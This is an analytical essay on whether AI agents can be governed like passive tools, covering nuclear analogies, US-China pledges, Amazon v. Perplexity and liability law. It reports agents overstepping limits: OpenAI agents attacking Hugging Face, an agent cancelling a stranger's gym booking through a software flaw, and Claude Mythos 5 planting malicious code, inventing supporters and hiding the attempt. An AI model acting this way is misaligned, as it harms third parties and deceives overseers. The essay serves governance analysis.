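Inspection depends more on the premise that the technology is passive. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements, and treat about eight kilograms of missing plutonium as possibly enough for a bomb. Governments may lie to inspectors, but plutonium's weight does not change because someone is inspecting it.

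Counting chips in a data centre is similar to inspecting uranium, and one of the works in Hatz's review argues that AI treaties could be about as verifiable as nuclear ones if they concentrated on hardware. Testing how a model behaves is different because the model may recognise the test. An "IAEA for AI" could use methods that have long worked for uranium to check how much computing power a company uses, but it would need new methods to certify that a model is safe.

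The response to a nuclear violation also assumes that someone decided to commit it. The IAEA reports violations to its board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council, and other governments then put pressure on the offender. Pressure works on a government that chose to cheat, but a government whose company has lost control of an AI agent may need technical help, and sanctions would give it a reason to hide the problem.

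In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would have controlled nuclear raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. Researchers usually conclude that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. That lesson is about governments, so it holds whether or not AI is passive.

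The plan was meant to take the decision away from individual governments, so in one respect it assumed less about them than deterrence does. But it still assumed that whoever held the material would control what happened to it. An international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI would end the race between countries, and with it much of the pressure to cut corners, but this would not by itself make the laboratory's agents follow instructions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a single company's test, where no rival was involved.

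### Locks on weapons

In 1960 members of the US Congress toured bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs mounted on allied aircraft, with a lone American sentry to guard them. Two years later President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons there. The locks prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code.

Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared permissive action link technology with the Soviet Union, and they want the United States and China to share safety technology for AI. They quote the former White House official Jason Matheny, who says "we need to find effectively the permissive action link for AI". He reasons that each side would want its competitor to use one too. This reasoning is sound and doesn't depend on deterrence, because a country benefits if its rival's weapons go off only on orders, even if it distrusts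 the people who give them.

The analogy with code locks on nuclear weapons depends more than the others on the weapon being passive. If a lock has a four-digit code and jams after ten wrong attempts, a thief who guesses at random has a 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000, chance of opening it. That calculation is right for a stolen bomb because the thief is the only adversary. An AI agent, unlike a bomb, might watch officers enter the code or search their email for it.

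The nuclear comparison works well for model weights that nobody is running. A developer can encrypt them and split the key between several officials, so that a thief who takes the file can't use it. For a running agent, the nearest equivalent is a rule that certain actions need a code the agent can't obtain. The rule's designers have to plan for the agent itself trying to get around it, as well as outsiders.

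Sharing the technology also takes trust. Hatz reports research on American nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that more complex safety technologies require each side to reveal more sensitive information. A coded lock is simple enough to describe in a speech. Methods for controlling an AI agent may be harder to share, because a method that works on one company's model may reveal a good deal about how the company built it.

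### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang adapted the idea to AI that far surpasses human ability. In their version, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to gain lasting dominance by building such a system, with methods ranging from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. Countries would expect this and so would not try.

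The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is meant to deter building a system rather than using one. Governments and companies decide whether to start building, and they can weigh the consequences, so it doesn't matter who would decide what the finished system does. Of the ideas borrowed from deterrence, this one holds up best if AI isn't passive. Governments that fear losing control of AI have a reason to sabotage a rival's project, as do governments that fear the rival.

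For the same gain and cost, the threat of sabotage also deters at a lower probability than the threat of retaliation, because a country whose project has been destroyed gains nothing, while one that suffers nuclear retaliation may already have gained something by its attack. A country threatened with sabotage holds back when p × C > (1 − p) × G, or p > G/(G + C). With a gain G of 40 and a cost C of 100, the break-even probability p is 40/140, or about 29%, compared with 40% for retaliation.

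The weak point is p, the chance that rivals notice in time and succeed. Everyone can see a nuclear explosion, but people outside a company can't easily see when a training run is about to produce a dangerous system, and there may be no clear moment when it does. Deterring ambitious projects also does little to prevent ordinary ones from producing dangerous systems. For example, a rival government watching for a bid for world dominance would have had no reason to watch the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

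### Did people always decide on nuclear use?

The premise that states decide on use is only roughly true of nuclear weapons themselves. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if the country was under attack and they couldn't reach him. He did this because an enemy who hoped to prevent retaliation by killing the president would think retaliation too unlikely to be deterred by it, and delegation made retaliation more likely. But delegation also meant that officers far from Washington could start a nuclear war during a breakdown in communications.

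The officers were still people, who could be afraid, doubt a report or wait for another one. Soviet planners discussed a retaliation system without officers but decided against it. The system they built, Perimeter, became operational in 1985 and was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a strike killed the leadership. Western writers nicknamed it the Dead Hand. As the journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire to the surviving missiles.

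Perimeter resembles a land mine more than an AI agent. It wasn't inert, since once active it could respond long after Soviet leaders were dead, but it followed a fixed rule and could not look for another. A rule like this can even strengthen deterrence by making retaliation certain, but only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and it became widely known in the West only in the 1990s. The system also gave Soviet leaders less reason to fire early on an uncertain warning, since they could expect retaliation even if they waited and died.

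A Soviet false alarm in 1983 showed how much an uncertain warning matters. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, had minutes to advise his superiors. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported a false alarm. He later said he had been about half sure. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

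In 1983, people made the decision, as the premise requires, but they had to base it on information from a machine. The Patriot crews of 2003 had less time than Petrov and trusted their system more, and three airmen died. Keeping a person in charge of the final step is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

These cases show that governments had to build human control over nuclear use, with locks, delegated orders and officers in bunkers, and that this control sometimes came close to failing. They don't make nuclear weapons active in the way that an AI agent can be, since neither Perimeter nor the satellites pursued an outcome or worked around the people in charge of them. The history of these controls is more useful for thinking about AI than the theory of deterrence, because the officials who designed them never assumed that states would automatically decide on use.

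### Other objections to the nuclear analogy

Critics usually object to the nuclear analogy on other grounds. Klyman and Piliero point out that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so a treaty can allow power generation and forbid the other two activities. AI has no such line, since the same model could help a chemist find a medicine or a terrorist make a nerve agent.

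They also stress how easily AI spreads. Reactors, fuel and scientists are hard to move across a border in secret, while anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. Users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further. And many organizations develop AI. Firms built 51 of the notable models of 2023, while governments built only two.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, raise three objections to the nuclear framework. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which provides less than 10% of the world's energy. It has no input that a group of countries can keep from everyone else. Its strategic value is also a matter of degree. A country with even one old nuclear weapon has a very different standing from a country with none, whereas having a somewhat better AI model is more like having somewhat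 better engines. They acknowledge that superintelligence might change this.

The two pairs of critics disagree about chips. Klyman and Piliero see dependence on scarce physical inputs as the one fortunate similarity between AI and the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn argue, in effect, that the scarcity is temporary, because smugglers have taken advanced chips to China, Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The evidence supports a middle position in which chip controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, an effect that Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept.

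These objections all concern who can obtain AI and for what purpose, and they would be just as strong if every AI system were a passive tool. The ease of copying AI undermines inspection and limits on chips, which hardly depend on states deciding on use, but it does little harm to coded locks, which depend on the weapon being passive. Klyman and Piliero reject most of the nuclear analogy but still recommend the lock, and the ten differences they list don't reveal this weakness.

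Their preferred alternatives partly share this weakness. They suggest copying the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Such agreements limit behaviour rather than hardware, so they don't go out of date when the ships change. But an admiral can promise how his captains will behave because they obey him. A government can make the same promise about an AI agent only as far as someone can predict its behaviour. The agreement's rule of giving advance notice would be easier to transfer to large training runs and dangerous incidents, as they propose, because only people have to keep it.

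### What the United States and China have said

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and agreed on the need to "maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. It was the first such agreement between the two countries, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, and came after China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it a good place to start and said that neither country was about to hand its weapons over to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

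The sentence treats human control as something that governments have to maintain, whereas most nuclear analogies take it for granted. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the warning systems that inform that decision, and a warning system failed in 1983. Sullivan's explanation also suggests that AI would gain control of a weapon only if a government gave it control. That is plausible for nuclear arsenals, which armed forces keep apart from ordinary networks, but OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face without permission.

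In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China published both commitments in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). If an attack began that nobody had ordered, a government could use the channel to tell its rival quickly that it was trying to stop the attack, though the rival would still have to decide whether to believe it.

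Xi met President Donald Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made with AI. He also said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His first statement covers every military decision, while his second covers only major actions. China's official account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", without limiting this to the military (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" and gave no details.

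Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* that the leaders released no joint text on AI. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The three accounts therefore can't be checked against an agreed wording, and they describe different commitments. "Involved" is the weakest word in them, because even a Patriot crew with a minute to overrule a computer was involved. Bessent also said that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved", which leaves open what happens after the launch. For example, people launched the hacking test at OpenAI, but its agents chose Hugging Face three days later.

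Thorbecke, a columnist at Bloomberg, calls the understanding the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation, but is more hopeful about each country's self-interest. China's government has strong reasons not to tolerate machines it can't control. Its AI safety framework of September 2026 added loss of control to the recognised risks, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has paid an outside body to test whether one of its models could escape human control. If both governments come to fear losing control of AI, their lack of agreement about its dangers may be less of an obstacle than most writers in Hatz's review expected.

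Even then, a promise of human control would be difficult to verify. Satellites can count missile silos and inspectors can weigh plutonium, but neither method can show whether the officer who approved a strike considered it or simply accepted the system's recommendation.

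## If a person supplies the goal, is the agent an extension of that person?

An AI agent usually does nothing until someone gives it a task. Defenders of the comparison with knives can use this fact to answer every incident described so far. They can say that a person supplied the goal and the system had no goal of its own, so whatever it did was the person's act, performed with a complicated instrument. On this view, a person still makes every decision that a harm depends on, because choosing the goal counts as choosing whatever the agent does to reach it.

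People already reason this way about simpler software. If a shopkeeper uses a program to send a notice to a thousand customers, people say the shopkeeper sent it, not the program. In *Mind the Gap*, a survey of legal definitions of agentic AI, Osmond and Jego (2026) apply similar reasoning to agents. They hold that an agent's instructions and tools fix its purpose, and that if it reads personal data it didn't need, it does so because a developer failed to restrict its access.

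### The philosophical case for extension

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle argued that people speak loosely when they say an automatic door "knows" when to open, but that the habit makes sense because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". He later compared three remarks about thirst. A person who has drunk nothing all day really is thirsty, while a lawn is thirsty only as a figure of speech. The French sentence for "I am very thirsty" has a meaning, but only because French speakers give it one. Searle called this borrowed meaning derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something, as a belief can be about rain. On his account, the goal in an agent's prompt is like the French sentence, since the words have a purpose only because someone typed them with that purpose.

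Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 with a story about a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their hibernating body until then. All the robot's goals come from its builder, but it has to find energy, judge which other robots to trust and change its plans for centuries while the builder sleeps. Dennett thought that people are in the robot's position, because natural selection built them to preserve their genes, and nobody concludes that genes make a person's decisions. Searle could reply that natural selection has no purposes to pass on, whereas the builder does. That reply defends his distinction between borrowed and original meaning, but it doesn't show that the builder makes the robot's decisions, because supplying a goal is different from deciding each step towards it.

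Deborah Johnson, an American philosopher of technology, reached a conclusion similar to Searle's in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She argued that a moral agent's action begins with a mental state, an intention to act, and that computers have no such states. But she didn't think computers were neutral, because designers build purposes into a system and users add their own when they put it to work, so people's intentions are always behind its behaviour. Her argument supports the claim that people are behind everything an agent does, but it gives less support to the claim that the *user* is, because the designers' intentions are also involved.

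In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm called some machines agents. He argued that self-driving cars and military robots pursue goals and follow rules within a limited domain, but under the supervision of people who can stop them. He saw this as a collaboration with a human in charge, and suggested identifying that human by asking who can start and stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, and who monitors and updates it.

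Sebastian Köhler's reply, *Instrumental Robots* (2020), accepted that such systems have supervised agency but denied that they collaborate with anyone. He argued that people use them, and that people can use an agent as an instrument. His view suits a defender of extension best, because it is consistent with all the evidence that AI systems steer towards outcomes.

But a person can use an agent without making its choices. If a sheepdog bites a walker while gathering the flock, the shepherd was using the dog but did not decide on the bite. Whether he is responsible for it is a separate question, and the one Nyholm and Köhler mainly had in mind. Nyholm's account also requires someone to be supervising, so it fits a driver with a foot near the brake better than it fits the runs Anthropic reviewed, some of which lasted more than a day without a human turn.

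### The gym waitlist

A small case from Australia shows how the argument works in everyday use. Andrew, who works in the AI industry, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent program running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to book him into a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve classes far beyond the normal limit. ABC News, part of Australia's public broadcaster, reported the case on 10 August 2026, according to a note by the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency. The note classes it as an example of goal misalignment (ASD, 2026).

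Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, whereas Men's Fitness reports that he asked whether it was possible. The agent found that the software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It then cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list and told Andrew that it had "tested this" and that he was now third. When he asked it to undo the cancellation, it said it couldn't add the person back, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

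The story depends largely on Andrew's own account. He has since deleted the blog post he wrote about it, and the developer of the booking software did not respond to Engadget. If it happened as he described, several parties contributed:

| Contribution | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The wish for a place in the class, and for a higher place on the waitlist | The user |
| Permission to use the booking site for him | The user |
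| The search for a weakness in the site | The agent |
| Using the weakness without asking first | The agent |
| The choice of the person at number one | The agent |
| Skill at finding such flaws, and probably the readiness to try one out on a stranger | Training |
| Software that let one customer cancel another's reservation | The makers of the booking system |

Andrew's request didn't determine who would lose a place. Three people were ahead of him, and cancelling any one of their places would have moved him up by one. If he only asked whether a move was possible, the agent also treated a question as an instruction. It could have answered him fully by saying that the site had a flaw, but that using it would take away someone else's place.

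Aikido Security later rebuilt the situation on a test site. According to ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026), the same model got round the booking limit in nine runs out of ten, and in two instances it then cancelled another member's confirmed booking. Its safety training was active, and in one run it expressed regret. The site and its flaws were the same each time, but the agent harmed another member only in some runs.

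Variation alone doesn't show that an agent made a choice. A defender of extension could point out that dice also land differently after the same throw, and nobody thinks that dice decide. But the two cancellations, unlike a roll of the dice, had a direction. Both removed an obstacle between the user and a class, just as a frog's detour brings it nearer the air. Since the results varied, the user didn't settle what would happen, and their shared direction shows that something other than chance did.

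### What a prompt leaves open

Any instruction short enough to be useful leaves most of the means unspecified. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a mild example in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He asked two agents to help with a task, and one of them emailed a colleague of his. He calls this his own fault, because he had earlier given the agent permission to send email. That permission made the email possible, but the agent decided whom to write to, when and about what, much as an employee with a company credit card decides what to buy.

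Some steps also require further steps, which become goals themselves. Mollick recounts a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge and access to the internet. The agent tried to solve the challenge by adding malicious code to a piece of software, not knowing that the software was unrelated. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent invented people to support it. When someone noticed, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look innocent. The researchers had supplied only the goal of solving the challenge. The agent adopted the goals of winning over the maintainer and then hiding the attempt along the way, and each made sense only because of the goal before it. Nobody was harmed, and the institute doesn't know whether the agent understood that the people it contacted were real.

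Osmond and Jego concede this point elsewhere in their survey, where they write that an agent's individual steps are "inherently unforeseeable by the original developer". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that an agent's instructions and tools fix its purpose, unless the purpose is only the final goal. But the person who lost a place at the gym lost it because of a step the agent took towards that goal. "Inherently" is also too strong, since after Aikido's tests anyone could predict that this model would probably get round the booking limit.

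An AI system may have no wishes or feelings of its own, but training leaves it with tendencies that it brings to every task, such as persisting when blocked or testing a flaw by using it. Suppose a thousand strangers ask the same model to get them into full classes, and in two hundred cases it cancels someone else's booking. The strangers have only the request in common, and people who make that request of a human assistant rarely expect such a result, so the common cause is the model. In Gray Swan's tests, models doing the same tasks cheated at very different rates, which also suggests that the behavior depends on the model.

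Developers also train models to refuse some requests, such as help with a fraud, whereas a hammer's maker can't stop a burglar from using it. An agent that refuses puts its developer's wishes above its user's, so at that moment it is hardly an extension of the user. These refusals are desirable, as is much else that developers build in, but they mean that an agent has more than one principal. The operator, the company that builds a product on the model, also adds instructions, often without showing them to the user.

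### Loyal knights

We don't usually regard a person who takes a goal from someone else as an extension of that person. In December 1170 four knights killed Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, after hearing King Henry II rage against him. Edward Grim, a clerk who was wounded trying to protect Becket, recorded that the king complained about his disloyal household but gave no order. The knights got their goal from Henry and chose the means themselves. Henry did penance for the killing, but historians still describe it as the knights' act.

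Perfect loyalty removes the risk that servants will work for themselves, but they can still misjudge what their master wants, or do something he would have forbidden if he had thought of it. A defender of extension will argue that Henry's knights, like employees, had wants of their own, and no doubt hoped for the king's favour, while an AI agent hopes for nothing. But even knights who wanted only to please Henry would have had to decide whether to argue with Becket, arrest him or kill him.

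The comparison with employees isn't perfect. An employee can resign and can feel that an order is wrong, and a firm that hires one knows roughly what people won't do to get a customer a better place in a queue. The last difference makes it less reasonable to treat an agent's acts as the user's. When a customer tells a receptionist "see if you can get me in earlier", both rely on a shared sense of the limits, so the receptionist will probably do only what the customer would accept. A user may have to guess what limits an agent will observe.

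### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers think a tool can literally become part of a person. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

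Clark and Chalmers listed the features that set Otto's notebook apart, because they didn't think everything a person consults is part of the mind. Otto relies on the notebook constantly, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there without checking. He also consciously accepted each entry at some time in the past, and the entry is there because he did. They were unsure whether this last feature is strictly necessary.

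An agent on a phone can be in constant use and always within reach, and many users accept what it does without checking. But Andrew had never agreed to cancel a stranger's place, and he tried to have the cancellation reversed when he learned of it. The agent made the decision itself, rather than retrieving one he had already made, and then told him.

Dropping the requirement of past acceptance would let more agents qualify as part of the user's mind. Oddly, an agent would qualify more easily the less the user checked it, because the user's trust would become more automatic. Yet the user would also be deciding less of what the agent does. Otto's trust is harmless because his notebook contains only what he put there, but a user who trusts an agent in the same way has delegated a great deal to it.

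Clark and Chalmers also allowed that other people might play the notebook's part, such as a partner who remembers things for both members of a couple, or a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals. So being an agent doesn't rule out being part of someone else's memory. But if the waiter took the customer's favourite dish from another table, nobody would say that the customer had taken it. The theory explains how a person's information can be stored elsewhere, but it was not meant to show that the acts of whoever stores it belong to that person too.

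### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts have faced a practical version of this question, which is whether an agent may go wherever its user may go. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on websites for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead, and chose not to identify the agent in the user-agent string, a line of text that tells a website what software is visiting. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of using agents "to covertly intrude" into its websites (Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

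In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agent while the case went on. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that customers' permission could not substitute for Amazon's. On that reasoning, an agent is closer to a friend with a borrowed membership card, whom the club can turn away even if the member was happy to lend it.

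On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, lifted the ban. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as meaning a person. They wrote that however advanced the Assistant might be, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On this reading, the user accesses the computer with the Assistant's help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed this interpretation as legally and technically correct.

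The ruling supports the extension argument less than it seems to, because the judges never considered whether the agent steers towards outcomes. The agent isn't a person under the statute, but neither is a guard dog, which can steer towards outcomes. The result depended heavily on how the product works, which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so the judges held that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers.

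That description also makes it awkward to call the Assistant an extension of its user. The user asks for a kettle, but the instructions about where to click come from Perplexity. Perplexity also decided to hide the agent's identity from Amazon, which served a company interest that the user might not share or know about. By the judges' account, the Assistant relies on direction from both the user and Perplexity, and the law attributes the entry to one of them.

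The judges also did not hold that an agent inherits its user's permissions. They had decided that Perplexity accessed nothing, so they did not need to ask whether anyone had authorised it. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, and they declined to say whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's acts under other laws. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), their reasoning rested partly on a fear that Amazon's interpretation would expose ordinary users to criminal prosecution for letting an agent shop for them.

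Ropes & Gray expect that the result might be different for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website directly from its maker's servers. The law professor Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, makes a similar point in his comments on it. He thinks that a software provider that does enough to help its users will at some point be treated legally as the one acting, and that nobody yet knows when that happens. A software industry group complained that the decision left "profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an agent is responsible for what it does (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)).

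On 10 September the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, so the August ruling stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continued in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Since the ruling rests on how Comet works, a successful challenge to Perplexity's account of the facts could matter a good deal.

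Amazon had by then also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice to shoppers that an unauthorised agent breaches conditions "to which our customers have agreed". An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants that can decline to take part. Meta also treats its assistant as separate from the customer when it says that Muse has "no visibility into people's passwords". That assurance would be unnecessary if Muse were an extension of its customers, who already know their own passwords.

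### How much did the person settle?

An agent can be more or less an extension of its user, and the degree can change from one step of a task to the next. If a user tells an agent to buy a particular kettle from a particular shop, the user has already made every important decision, and it is fair to say that the user bought the kettle. If the instruction is to find a good kettle for under £40, the agent picks the kettle, as a friend might. The purchase is still the user's, because the user knew what kind of choice the agent would make and was willing to accept any reasonable result. If the kettle is sold out and the agent cancels another customer's order to free one, the agent is not acting as the user's extension in that step, though it was during the search.

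Whether an agent's action is an extension of the user depends on whether the user ordered it, could have expected it, or had a real chance to stop it. A short task that can be done in only a few ways will usually meet this test. So will a longer one if the agent shows the user each irreversible action beforehand and the user reads it. Extension is a poor description when an agent works alone for hours, meets obstacles that its user never imagined, and gets round them in ways that training made likely. OpenAI's agents were in that situation when they turned from a test of hacking skill to a real company.

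A user's knowledge also changes the answer. Before that August, few gym-goers could have guessed that an agent would cancel a stranger's booking. If a later user has read about Aikido's tests and estimates a 20% chance of a cancellation per request, the chance of at least one cancellation over five requests is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A user who keeps asking has accepted that a stranger will probably lose a place, even though the agent still picks the stranger. A user who tells the agent to clear the people ahead off the list has personally decided to remove them, even if only the agent could have found the flaw.

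## Who answers for harm that no person ordered?

When an AI agent causes harm its user didn't choose, someone still has to bear the loss. The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" implies that users answer for harm because they chose it. That is fair when someone shoots out a window, because the shooter chose to do it and the gun made no decision.

Suppose a florist tells an AI agent to keep her cold room below 5°C over a hot weekend, and goes home. On Saturday the building's electricity supply reaches its limit and the cold room starts to warm. The agent finds that the building's control software lets any tenant switch off another tenant's equipment. It switches off the butcher's freezer, and £4,000 worth of meat spoils.

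If the florist had unplugged the butcher's freezer herself, the slogan's rule would rightly make her pay. But she asked only for cold flowers. Applied strictly, the rule either holds her responsible for a choice she didn't make or, since nobody chose to spoil the meat, leaves the butcher with the loss. This problem doesn't arise with passive artifacts. An inert tool would have done nothing after she left, and a tool without goals wouldn't have looked for spare electricity. She would have known beforehand what a predictable tool might do. If the butcher had come in and switched the freezer back on, a non-resistant tool would have left it on.

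### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could predict and control what the machine did. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, he reasoned, so neither its maker nor its operator has enough control to be fairly blamed. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover some of the harm they do.

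Most of today's agents run on frozen weights, so they don't learn in quite the way Matthias described. His argument still applies, because developers can't fully predict what a trained model will do even when its weights stay the same.

Deborah Johnson, who holds that computers are never moral agents, replied in 2015 that the responsibility gap opens only if people accept arrangements under which nobody answers for a machine. On a closely related view, a developer who releases a system they can't predict can answer for the choice to release it.

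This reply is strongest for companies whose agents do a great many tasks. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that one task in 10,000 will damage a stranger's property, at an average cost of £4,000. If the developer sells a million tasks, it should expect about 100 such cases, costing £400,000 in total, or 40p per task. It can add 40p to the price or buy insurance without knowing which tasks will cause damage or foreseeing the case of the butcher's freezer. If making the agent ask before it touches other people's equipment costs 10p per task and prevents half the damage, it is worth doing, because it saves 20p in damage per task.

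The reply is weaker for the florist, who set one task and had no way of knowing the rate. It also leaves part of Matthias's point unanswered, since someone who switched off the freezer on purpose would deserve a kind of blame that neither the florist nor the developer deserves. But people can owe compensation without deserving blame, and courts have long ordered them to pay it.

### One freezer, three legal models

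*AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, summarises the ordinary law. Most claims require the victim to show fault, meaning intention or a lack of reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays regardless of fault. The analysis mentions defective products, employees and dangerous animals, each of which offers a model for the butcher's claim.

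If the law treats the agent as a product, the butcher can sue the developer. Manufacturers can be strictly liable for damage that a defective product causes, and American courts often call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided a foreseeable risk. An agent that asked before switching off a neighbour's equipment would be such an alternative, so the butcher has a good case. But it is hard to say what counts as a defect in an agent. Unlike a crack in a brake, a tendency that appears once in 10,000 tasks may come from the same persistence that makes the agent useful.

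Courts also have to decide whether AI systems are products. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, treats ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Its ten counts also include negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026).

If the agent is like an employee, the butcher sues the florist, because employers answer for wrongs that employees commit within the job, even wrongs the employer didn't order. A shop assistant who unplugged the freezer to save the flowers would have been doing the job badly, and the florist would probably have to pay. An assistant who did it out of a private grudge might be acting outside the job. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expects that owners of "rogue AI" may try a similar defence. It would be weak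 here, because the agent switched off the freezer to do what the florist had asked.

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) examines how far the law and economics of delegation apply to AI. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user hasn't said which platforms are off limits, when the agent should report back, or whether it may hire other agents. The same questions come up with human employees, and employers deal with them through incentives, monitoring and the enforcement of rules. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with agents that work at enormous speed and make decisions people can't interpret.

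One justification for making employers pay for harm their staff cause is that employers can choose, train and supervise those staff. The florist can do very little of this with an AI agent, while its developer can do a great deal. In some ways the developer fits the role of employer better than she does, or at least resembles an agency that supplies temporary staff.

An employer usually pays only if the employee did something wrong, and many wrongs depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs lack intentions of the human kind, so a rule that depends on intention could let people escape liability by having software do the work. They propose objective standards,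 which courts already apply to people. A court can presume that an actor intended the foreseeable results of its conduct, or it can ignore intention and compare the conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. The people and companies behind the program are then liable if its conduct falls short, and they should not owe less care because they replaced a human worker with a machine.

In the butcher's case, the court would consider whether a reasonable assistant would have switched off a neighbour's freezer without asking. It plainly would not have, and the court can reach that conclusion without examining what went on inside the model.

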